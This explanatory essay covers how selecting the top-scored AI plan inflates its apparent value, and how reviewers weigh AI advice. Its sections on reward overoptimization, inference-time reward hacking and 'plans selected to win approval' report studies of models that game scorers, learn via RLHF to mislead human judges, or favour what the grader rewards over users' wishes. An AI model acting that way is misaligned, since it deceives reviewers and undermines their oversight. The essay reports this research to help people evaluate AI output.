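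Splitting the data before building the rule worked, because each rule was then tested only on customers who had played no part in making it. This reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in eight settings where Li knew the true effects, though seven of the eight reused the same background data. Because each split produces a slightly different rule, the estimate now measures the value of the company's method for making rules, not the value of the particular rule it is about to adopt. For an AI planner, this means that holding data back from the scoring model isn't enough if those data still helped to pick the winner.

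### Correcting the winner without a prior

In 2024, economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey published "inference on winners", a method that needs neither a prior nor fresh data. As Berman and colleagues describe it, the analyst treats the winner's score as a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score, because a lower score would not have won. The analyst then finds the true value for which the observed score would be the median of the possible draws.

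In the warehouse example, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the runner-up's score. If the winner scored 179 and the runner-up 120, with independent errors of 30, the corrected estimate is 178. If the runner-up scored 175, it is 27. A poor plan with very good luck would produce a score just above a high runner-up's, and without a prior the analyst has no grounds for calling such luck unlikely. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but it is of little use to someone who has to approve one plan. Berman and colleagues note that the range of plausible values can become infinitely wide when the leaders are close.

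Andrews and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid. They first calculate a cautious range for every option at once, wide enough to hold whichever one wins, and then keep the correction within that range. This weakens the guarantee, according to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), because the hybrid's ranges contain the true value as often as promised over all cases taken together, but no longer for each particular winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that the method assumes the errors are bell-shaped and the analyst knows or can estimate their sizes and correlations, and that its ranges stay slightly wider than uncorrected ones even when the winner is far ahead. A reviewer would also need the runner-up's score, which approval screens rarely show.

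### Trials on language models

In October 2026 Hu and Tang reported a test of shrinkage on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model reads its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores these on a small set of questions, the selection items, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The three tasks were classifying questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In some runs Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items, which the system never used for choosing, to closely approximate the rewrite's true value.

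The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting, so the system was mostly choosing among harmful changes.

With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average of its round was real. The system could estimate that share from its own records of which questions each rewrite got right, because these show how much of the difference between two rewrites is chance. Using this estimate to shrink the winners' leads brought their average within 0.6 points of the held-out average, compared with 5.0 points without shrinking. The estimate from any single run was imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

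Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance. They compared the *greedy* rule, which keeps any rewrite that measures better, with more careful rules. One kept a rewrite only if its shrunken estimate, calculated with a prior from earlier runs, was positive. Over whole runs with 16 selection items, it finished 2.1 points below the greedy rule, though the uncertainty range included no difference. Another chose the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, and finished 1.6 points below. Requiring statistical significance lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on the question-classifying task, because most of the available improvements did not pass the test.

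The careful rules improved single decisions made with fresh questions, mainly by accepting fewer changes. Hu and Tang offer a possible explanation for why these rules did not improve the search as a whole. The system used the same 16 questions in every round, so an instruction that had won partly by luck kept its lucky score. Later rewrites had to beat that score, so the greedy rule may already have been stricter than it looked. For a reviewer, the result fits the difference between ranking and approval, because shrinkage made the reported number much more accurate but did not improve the search.

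The reported scores were too high to use without a discount. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's selection score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points above. Hu and Tang also found inflated gains with GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, when they started it from an already good program and gave it 16 items. The reported gains were 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

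Adding up shrunken gains over a whole run removed most of the overstatement on average. In individual settings, the estimates still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high, which Hu and Tang attribute to error that all the candidates share. Scoring the first and latest instructions again on 64 unused questions removed the bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, while adding a tenth to the cost of the run. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

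These conditions suited shrinkage. Every question had a right answer, and most of the noise came from using too few questions, so the size of the noise could be estimated from the records. Shrinkage is harder to apply when an AI grades warehouse plans by its own judgement, because that leaves no such records.

Sometimes almost none of the apparent improvement is real. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with the simple prompt that they started from. They grouped the comments by the identities mentioned and scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. The best of the 36 gained 1.9 percentage points. To see what luck alone would produce, they redrew the test comments at random 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt had any real advantage, and recorded the highest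 of the 36 results each time. These averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's actual gain. None of the prompts significantly improved accuracy over the whole test either.

With candidates this similar, the reliability is close to zero, so the best estimate for the winner is close to the value of a typical candidate. But on a second task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, Marchenko and Somov found that the best prompt gained more than luck could explain. Their check is useful to a reviewer because it needs only the candidates' existing results and allows for errors the candidates share. It depends on the number of candidates, since it measures how much the best of that many would gain by luck.

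### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage requires a prior, made up of a typical value and a spread, and critics object that these can be as hard to find as the plan's true value. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, who used to work on cost-effectiveness at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith calls it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple-looking solution that depends on something people don't usually have, in this case the prior.

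Christian Smith accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation that has many past estimates and carefully measured results. Charities choosing between new causes have neither. Some people suggest treating every possibility as equally likely, but "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Others suggest relying on intuition, and Smith replies that an intuition need not correspond to any definite distribution either. Calling the result Bayesian would make ordinary careful thinking look more exact than it is.

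Choosing a very wide prior, to assume as little as possible, doesn't avoid the problem. A vague bell curve for the effects of drugs assumes little about any one drug, but Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, points out that anyone who writes one down is claiming to know exactly how those effects vary. Senn calls such priors "infinitely informative about themselves". Getting that knowledge from data would take the true effects of dozens of drugs, and perhaps of thousands.

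A reviewer who chooses no prior and takes a score of 179 at face value is implicitly using the formula with a reliability of 1. That is correct only if the scores contain no error or if true values vary without limit. Neither is plausible for cost-saving plans for a warehouse, so a rough prior can easily be closer to the truth.

Reviewers may not need a precise prior, because they only have to decide whether the plan clears the hurdle of 150. With a typical value of 100 and errors with a standard deviation of 30, a score of 179 shrinks to less than 150 unless the standard deviation of the true savings is above 39. A reviewer who is sure that it is below 39 can reject the plan without a more exact estimate.

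Mudd and colleagues used simulated experiments to test what happens when the prior is wrong. In some, the assumed average effect was wrong. In others, extreme effects were more common than a bell curve predicts, or a second, unrecorded measure had influenced the selection. Ordinary shrinkage worked best when the prior was right. A more flexible version, which varies the amount of shrinkage between experiments, coped better with a wrong prior and beat the uncorrected estimates in every setting they tried. They then used the first results of 167 real experiments at Meta to predict the results when Meta ran them again. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% and the flexible version by 21%. However, Meta runs many similar experiments, so it is the kind of organisation where Christian Smith expects the method to work.

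An AI that scores thousands of warehouse plans a year could build up the same kind of record, if someone tracks the results. A plan unlike any before it is harder to discount, because reviewers can disagree about what to compare it with. One reviewer might compare the robot fleet with earlier automation projects, which typically saved 60, and another with the AI's other proposals for a large and inefficient site, which typically save 140. Even if both accept a reliability of 0.5, the first shrinks a score of 179 to 120 and the second to 160, which puts their estimates on opposite sides of the hurdle. For such cases, Christian Smith advises checking whether the option still looks good under several quite different models, asking experts who think about the problem in different ways, and preferring options whose results can be observed early. For the robots, that could mean a trial in one aisle.

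## When more search makes the chosen plan worse

Shrinking every score by the same proportion works when the scoring errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the plan's quality. Under those conditions, a longer search finds a better plan on average, even though its score overstates its quality by more. If either condition fails, the top-ranked plan can stop improving as the search grows, and can end up worse than a plan picked at random.

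### Rare but enormous errors

The *tail* of a distribution is the far end, where the extreme values are. Bell curves have thin tails. In the warehouse, where the errors have a standard deviation of 30, fewer than one plan in a million would get a score at least 150 too high. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, large values become rare much more slowly (strictly, more slowly than any exponential curve), so an enormous error is not much less likely than a large one.

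Suppose nine in ten warehouse plans would save 100 and the rest would save 160. The table shows the chance that a plan with a given score is one that would save 160, for two kinds of scoring error. Both have a standard deviation of 30, but one follows a bell curve and the other a heavy-tailed curve (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom).

| Score | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
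|---|---|---|
| 180 | 76% | 78% |
| 220 | 98% | 56% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 31% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 13% |

A plan can score 300 because it is a good plan worth 160 with an error of 140, or an ordinary plan worth 100 with an error of 200. On the bell curve, the smaller error is over 80,000 times as likely as the larger one, so the plan is almost certainly good. On the heavy-tailed curve, the smaller error is only four times as likely. Ordinary plans are nine times as common as good ones, so the plan is probably ordinary. At a score of 1,000, the smaller error is only 1.3 times as likely, so the score is almost no evidence that the plan is good.

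*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains the contrast by how plans reach very high scores. When quality and error both follow bell curves, an extreme amount of either is so improbable that the highest scores usually combine some of each. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from a single huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, plans above a score threshold become no better than average as the threshold rises.

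A larger pool of candidates is more likely to include extreme scores. In a variation on the original warehouse example, one plan in a hundred contains a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, that gives it a score of about 1,000 regardless of how much it would really save.

| Candidate plans | Chance that a slip wins | Winner's average true value without slips | With slips | Overstatement with slips |
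|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 125 | 123 | 68 |
| 20 | 18% | 140 | 132 | 196 |
| 100 | 63% | 153 | 119 | 590 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 169 | 100 | 900 |

With slips, the chosen plan's true value peaks at a little over 20 candidates. By 1,000 candidates, the chosen plan is no better than a random one.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assume that true values have an upper limit and calculate the true value of the top-ranked plan as the number of candidates grows without end. With bell-curve errors, it approaches the upper limit. With Laplace errors, an intermediate case in which errors become rarer by the same factor for each extra point, it levels off somewhere above average. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to the average. Their simulations of up to 512 candidates agreed, except that with only slightly heavy tails the fall hadn't yet begun at 512.

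It isn't clear how often real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at two *reward models*, models that developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. That suggests thin-tailed errors, although each score combines quality and error, and the test couldn't separate the two.

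### The score rises while quality falls

In best-of-*n*, a model writes *n* answers and a scoring model picks one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of the chosen answer changes as *n* grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the large one, then used the smaller models to choose answers and the large one to score the chosen answers.

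The smaller models' scores kept rising as *n* grew, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*. A simple formula fitted the true gain over an unselected answer:

$$\text{true gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The constants α and β depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then checked it in an experiment that went up to 60,000.

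The gain peaks when *d* is α/2β and disappears when *d* is twice that. Because *d* grows very slowly with *n*, the damage does too. If the peak came at 100 answers, the gain would disappear at about 5 million. A developer who tested 100 answers and then 200 would barely notice that the peak had passed.

Scorers trained on more data gave better results. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and searched up to 8,192 answers. The best true quality each scorer could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain took many times more data. In their theory, the same logarithm limits how much search is useful, so a scorer trained on little data supports only a short search. Both experiments used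 a model as the standard of truth, so neither measured how much people would have liked the answers.

Gao and colleagues also derive the shrinkage formula and point out that it cannot explain why true quality fell in their results. If independent bell-curve errors were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score.

### Bad plans with widely scattered scores

More search can make the chosen plan worse if scoring errors have heavy tails. It can also do so if bad plans are harder to score accurately than good ones, even when every error follows a bell curve.

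Suppose good warehouse plans score an average of 160 with a standard deviation of 30, and bad plans score an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 50. In a small pool, a good plan usually scores highest. The highest of *N* good scores averages 160 + 30*e*<sub>N</sub>, and the highest of *N* bad scores averages 100 + 50*e*<sub>N</sub>. These two averages are equal when *e*<sub>N</sub> reaches 3, at about 450 plans of each kind. In larger pools, a bad plan scores highest more and more often. If the bad scores had a standard deviation of 60, the two averages would be equal at about 27 plans of each kind.

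Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more widely spread. Yano and colleagues propose fitting two bell curves to the scores as they come in and stopping the search when the top score expected from the lower, wider curve is about to reach that of the other. The method needs no answer key. It improved accuracy where longer searches did harm, but not where they helped. It also assumes that answers are simply right or wrong, which isn't true of warehouse plans.

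Gui and colleagues tested how common such failures are, using public data on 13 reward models and five types of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall. One of these reward models was most accurate when choosing between two answers, and by 32 its accuracy had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. Three others did worse than a random pick as soon as they had any choice, and at 32 answers they were 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than one. The failures were rare, but some were large, and the tests could not detect any that begin beyond 32 answers.

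### Finding the peak

Whether quality peaks depends on how it changes along the ranking. Let *u* be a plan's position among all the plans the AI might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true value of plans at that position. The winner of *N* candidates then has an average true value of

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The factor *Nu*<sup>N−1</sup> describes where in the ranking the winner is likely to come from. With 64 candidates, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1%, so a scorer that is accurate across almost all of the ranking can still lead to a bad choice.

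In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that quality must eventually fall if *Q* slopes downwards at the very top, where higher scores go with worse plans. If *Q* also slopes upwards at the bottom, quality rises first and then falls. The peak can come before the search reaches two candidates, in which case any selection does harm. They also conclude that quality can change direction only once as *N* grows.

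That last claim is too broad. Suppose plans in the bottom half of the ranking are worth 0, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile are worth 1, those from the 90th to the 99th are worth 0.5, and the top 1% are worth 1. The formula then gives a *V* that rises until *N* is 5, falls until *N* is about 25, and rises again. Gui and colleagues prove a narrower claim, that *V* cannot change direction more often than *Q* does. So if *Q* has a single peak, *V* has at most one.

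When there is only one peak, finding it is straightforward. The method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, HedgeTune, starts from a sample of answers with both scores and true quality. It converts the scores to positions in the ranking and solves for the *N* at which one more candidate would bring no further gain:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made score and quality disagree only in the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned rule chose answers about 10% better than the top-scoring one. They also trained small reward models on preference labels, a quarter of them wrong in some runs, and used the models to rank answers to 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell, they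 found the best setting by an ordinary search over the possible values. Where the scorer always disagreed with true quality, the best setting was to ignore it. HedgeTune needs true quality for a sample of answers, which few organisations have for their plans.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach needs no measurements of true quality. Scorers learn from typical answers, but a long search turns up unusual ones, which they may badly misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from the score. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the size of the error is the penalty.

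They generated up to 512 answers to each question with a small Llama model and trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
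| Score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the fall. On the two harder tests, choosing by familiarity alone worked best, so the scorer's ratings were making the choice worse. Part of the benefit may come from the form of the answers. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the scorer overrated an answer that was long, wrong and not in the required format. Familiarity would also be a poor guide if the best warehouse plan were unusual, because the penalty would lower that plan's score for being unfamiliar, just as it would for a mistake.

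### A larger discount and a lower-ranked plan

If errors follow a bell curve of known size, a reviewer who has the score doesn't need to know how many candidates there were. But this requires knowing the shape of the errors all the way into the tail, and a record of past plans covers only the part of the tail that past searches reached. If an AI that has always written 20 plans starts writing 1,000, its winners will have scores in a range where the old record has almost no data. A reviewer who relied on a line fitted to that record would still credit the winner with half of its lead over a typical plan, when the real share might be close to zero. The reviewer should therefore discount the lead by a larger fraction as *N* grows, unless outcomes from searches of the new size show that the old fraction still holds.

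The best plan to approve may also be further down the list. In the warehouse with slips and 100 candidates, the top-ranked plan is worth 119 on average, the second-ranked 136 and the third-ranked 142. A reviewer who sees only the top-ranked plan has nothing to compare it with. One who saw all the scores would easily spot a plan scored at 1,000 when the others scored 200 or less, but might still miss subtler errors.

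If outcomes are available for a sample of tasks, the developer can limit the search. Gui and colleagues used half of their questions to decide where a limit was needed and how low to set it, then tested the limits on the other half. Accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations where top scores were misleading, and by 0.9 points across all 65.

### Plans selected to win approval

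A reviewer who reads a plan closely can catch mistakes in the AI's score, as long as the reviewer and the scorer make different mistakes. That protection weakens when developers build the scorer to predict human approval, as with reward models. Thomas and Kwa consider an AI that searches for research proposals that people rate highly. Because the human rating is the score, the search favours proposals that people overrate.

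Suppose the warehouse scorer predicts the reviewer's own estimates perfectly, and those estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 30. The top-ranked of 20 plans will seem to the reviewer to save 179 on average, when it would save 140. The reviewer's estimate matches the AI's score and seems to confirm it, but both contain the same error. The reviewer's opinion can't serve as a fresh re-scoring, because the AI used a prediction of that opinion to choose the plan.

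A scorer trained on other people's judgements causes the same problem to the extent that the reviewer shares their weaknesses. If most people overrate long, confident plans, the search will find such plans, and the reviewer will probably overrate them too.

Training can have the same effect without any visible search. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Gao and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell both when they trained a model against a scorer and when they picked the best of *n*. After such training, the AI may write only one plan, so a reviewer who is truthfully told there was one candidate still can't tell how much selection shaped it. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but in Gao's experiments this had much the same effect as stopping the training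 early. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn extremely high scores with hardly any drift while being no more useful than before.

One reader of the post by Thomas and Kwa objected that treating the rater's mistakes as random noise is too optimistic. The reader argued that an expert usually judges a proposal soundly, but not if the proposal is cleverly manipulative. The error would then depend on how the proposal was designed to influence the expert, and no fixed discount would correct for it.

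In their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human approval has such an effect. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions, or its computer programs, were correct. After the training, people were more likely to approve the work, but it was not correct more often. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Nobody had set out to make the models misleading. But the models were small by today's standards and the judges had little time, so a careful reviewer with good tests might have caught more of the mistakes.

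A model might also learn to aim at whatever its grader rewards. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of training and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what they had been taught the grader rewarded. If the grader rewards plans that reviewers approve, a model like this would favour approval over a plan's merit. However, the evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, and the researchers created the conflict themselves, so the test doesn't show how often a planner in ordinary use would face such a choice.

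An AI that did aim for approval could be good at getting it. Hackenburg and colleagues' June 2026 study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study doesn't show whether AI planners come to use this ability on their reviewers. A warehouse manager can also check more than a person deciding whether to donate, by comparing a plan's claims with stock records and wage bills.

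## How much weight people give to AI advice

A reviewer who knows the warehouse will often have an opinion of a plan before seeing the AI's score. Psychologists use an experiment called the *judge-advisor system* to measure how far advice moves people in this position. Each participant estimates something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then sees another estimate and gives a final answer, often with a bonus for accuracy. The weight on advice, *w*, is how far the participant moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees an estimate of 163 and settles on 151 has moved 8 of the 20 pounds, so *w* is 0.4. Researchers usually count anyone who moves away from the advice as a 0, which makes the averages slightly too high.

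Across 129 samples totaling 17,296 participants, people give advice an average weight of 0.39. The weight rises to 0.48 when the adviser sounds expert. It falls to 0.32 when the adviser sounds poor, which is only slightly lower than the 0.37 for an adviser with a neutral description. The real average may be lower than 0.39, because studies that find low weights seem to get published less often.

Whether 0.39 is too low depends on the quality of the advice. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is the best guess, so the right weight is 0.5. More generally, as the thesis chapter *Context of advice* explains, each estimate should count in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. The right weight on advice is then

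$$w^* = \frac{\text{variance of own errors}}{\text{variance of own errors} + \text{variance of the adviser's errors}}$$

If the errors in a reviewer's estimates have a standard deviation of 60 and those in the AI's have 30, the right weight on the AI's estimate is 60²/(60² + 30²), or 0.8. This calculation assumes that nobody chose the AI's estimate because it was high.

An average can also hide what individuals do. A weight of 0.39 could mean that everyone moves 39% of the way to the advice, or that 39 people in 100 adopt it and 61 ignore it. *Seeking advice* notes that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues study the separate strategies behind the average in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*.

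### Why people hold back

Psychologists call the usual underweighting of advice *egocentric discounting*, and they disagree about its cause. *Seeking advice* describes one explanation, that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Another is overconfidence, since people tend to rate their own judgement above their peers'.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis, offers a more charitable explanation. Participants would earn more if they took more advice, but on this view they bring a well-founded caution from ordinary life, where trusting a careless or dishonest adviser can do them harm.

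These explanations suggest different remedies. If people hold back because they can't see the adviser's reasons, the page of reasons that comes with an AI's plan should make them move further toward its advice. If they are overconfident, the reasons may have little effect, and a record of their own past errors should help more.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* in a 2015 paper. Their participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, either their own or another participant's. Those who first saw how the algorithm had performed, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, though they were more forgiving of human mistakes. The algorithm was more accurate than a typical participant, so avoiding it made their forecasts less accurate.

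Participants in the paper's studies who had not seen the algorithm's results either preferred it to the human forecaster or had no preference. As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, the paper did not find that people distrust algorithms in general, though later writers often cite it as proof that they do.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A reviewer who can edit a plan may therefore accept an AI's proposal more readily than one who can only approve or reject it. Greater willingness to use the AI doesn't mean the reviewer's edits improve the plan.

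Logg and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to the same advice depending on its source. Everyone in an experiment saw the same numbers, but some participants were told they came from people and others that they came from an algorithm. In the first three experiments, both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' estimates.

| Task | Participants | Weight when the source was human | Weight when the source was an algorithm |
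|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict whether one person will find another attractive | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the weight again, with new participants | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

People gave the algorithm's advice more weight than human advice every time, even when the subject was romance. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, the researchers wrongly expected human advice to receive more weight, by 0.14 on average.

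People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment, 671 participants received advice from either one randomly chosen person or an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The right weight is about 0.5 for one random peer and close to 1 for the combined judgement of 314 people, so participants underweighted the algorithm much more than the person.

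### What tips people one way or the other

The two sets of results differ partly because Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm make errors, while Logg's never learned how accurate it was. A warehouse reviewer who follows up top-ranked plans with scores of 179 will also see errors, because those plans save only 140 on average. If the reviewer reacts as Dietvorst's participants did and returns to plans written by people, the warehouse loses the benefit of the AI's search. Shrinking the scores would correct the inflation and keep that benefit.

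People are also less likely to choose an algorithm over themselves than over someone else. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus in a task about airline passengers. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while in the other, 66% chose it over their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger.

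Experts give less weight to all advice. Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security to estimate a stranger's weight and to forecast Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack and the timing of Brexit. The public again gave algorithms more weight than people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The accuracy comparison covers only three forecasts, so it is weak evidence that the experts were wrong to be cautious. But a warehouse manager resembles the professionals more than the public, and may well give advice less weight than most participants in these experiments did.

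People favour an algorithm's advice more strongly on harder questions, at least when the question has a right answer. For *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021), Bogert, Schecter and Watson ran three experiments with about 1,500 participants, who counted the people in photographs of crowds. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, participants gave the algorithm about 0.11 more weight than the average guess on easy photographs, and a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, where each participant saw both kinds of advice, they preferred the algorithm only on hard photographs. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect.

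In their third experiment, participants saw double the true number half of the time. This reduced the weight they gave to the crowd by 0.11 and to the algorithm by a little over 0.14. The larger reduction for the algorithm is what Dietvorst's work would suggest, but both reductions are small for advice that was wrong by 100%.

In 2024, Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund proposed another way to reconcile the findings, arguing that people respond differently to hypothetical questions than they do when making real judgements. If so, surveying managers about whether they would trust an AI's plan is a poor way to predict what they will do with one.

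### Advice from language models

Most of these experiments gave participants a single number from an algorithm they knew almost nothing about. A chatbot can explain its advice and answer questions, and recent studies have tested whether conversation changes how people respond.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. Those with an adviser stated a provisional amount before the conversation.

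Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The amount people named before the conversation strongly predicted how much they gave. The analysis included 572 people, counting the advisers, so the study could have missed a small effect.

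The chatbot may not have changed people's decisions because it usually agreed with them. It affirmed the participant's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. The June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI was far better than canvassers at raising donations, measured how well AI can persuade, while Maier's chatbot was instructed only to advise.

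Other recent findings are mixed. According to Maier and colleagues, Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that people in economic games preferred human advice, and that it made them more generous than AI advice did. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reported that people readily follow personal advice from AI, though it doesn't improve their well-being. Decisions about generosity and personal problems have no correct answers to check against, so these studies can't show whether people gave the advice too much or too little weight. They do suggest that a reviewer's praise for an AI is weak evidence of how much its scores affect the reviewer's decisions.

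### Too much faith in one's own judgement

A reviewer can give advice too little weight by overestimating their own accuracy or by underestimating the AI's, and the weight alone doesn't show which mistake they made. Suppose again that the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 60 and the AI's have 30, so that the right weight is 0.8. A reviewer who believes that their own errors have a standard deviation of only 30 will give the AI a weight of 0.5. So will a reviewer who judges their own accuracy correctly but believes that the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 60.

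Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the two in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants were paid to judge accurately whether statements were true or false. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true, so anyone who followed a 95% prediction would be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its prediction did significantly worse than they would have done by following it. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from combining the available information badly.

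Agarwal and colleagues compared the beliefs of people who saw the AI's predictions with those of people who didn't, to estimate how much weight participants gave to the AI and to their own impressions. Participants gave the AI about as much weight as they should have but gave their own impressions far too much, so their main mistake was overconfidence in themselves. An earlier study, of radiologists, instead attributed mistakes to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may vary with the task and the people.

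Participants also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, but this did little to the quality of their own information.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's predictions for those remaining cases added almost nothing, but it helped significantly when people had to decide every case. They used the first part of the experiment to forecast the accuracy of five arrangements, then tried all five. Each result was within 1.6 percentage points of its forecast. In an August 2026 revision, they estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. People would receive a much smaller but still substantial share of the cases, and accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided every case.

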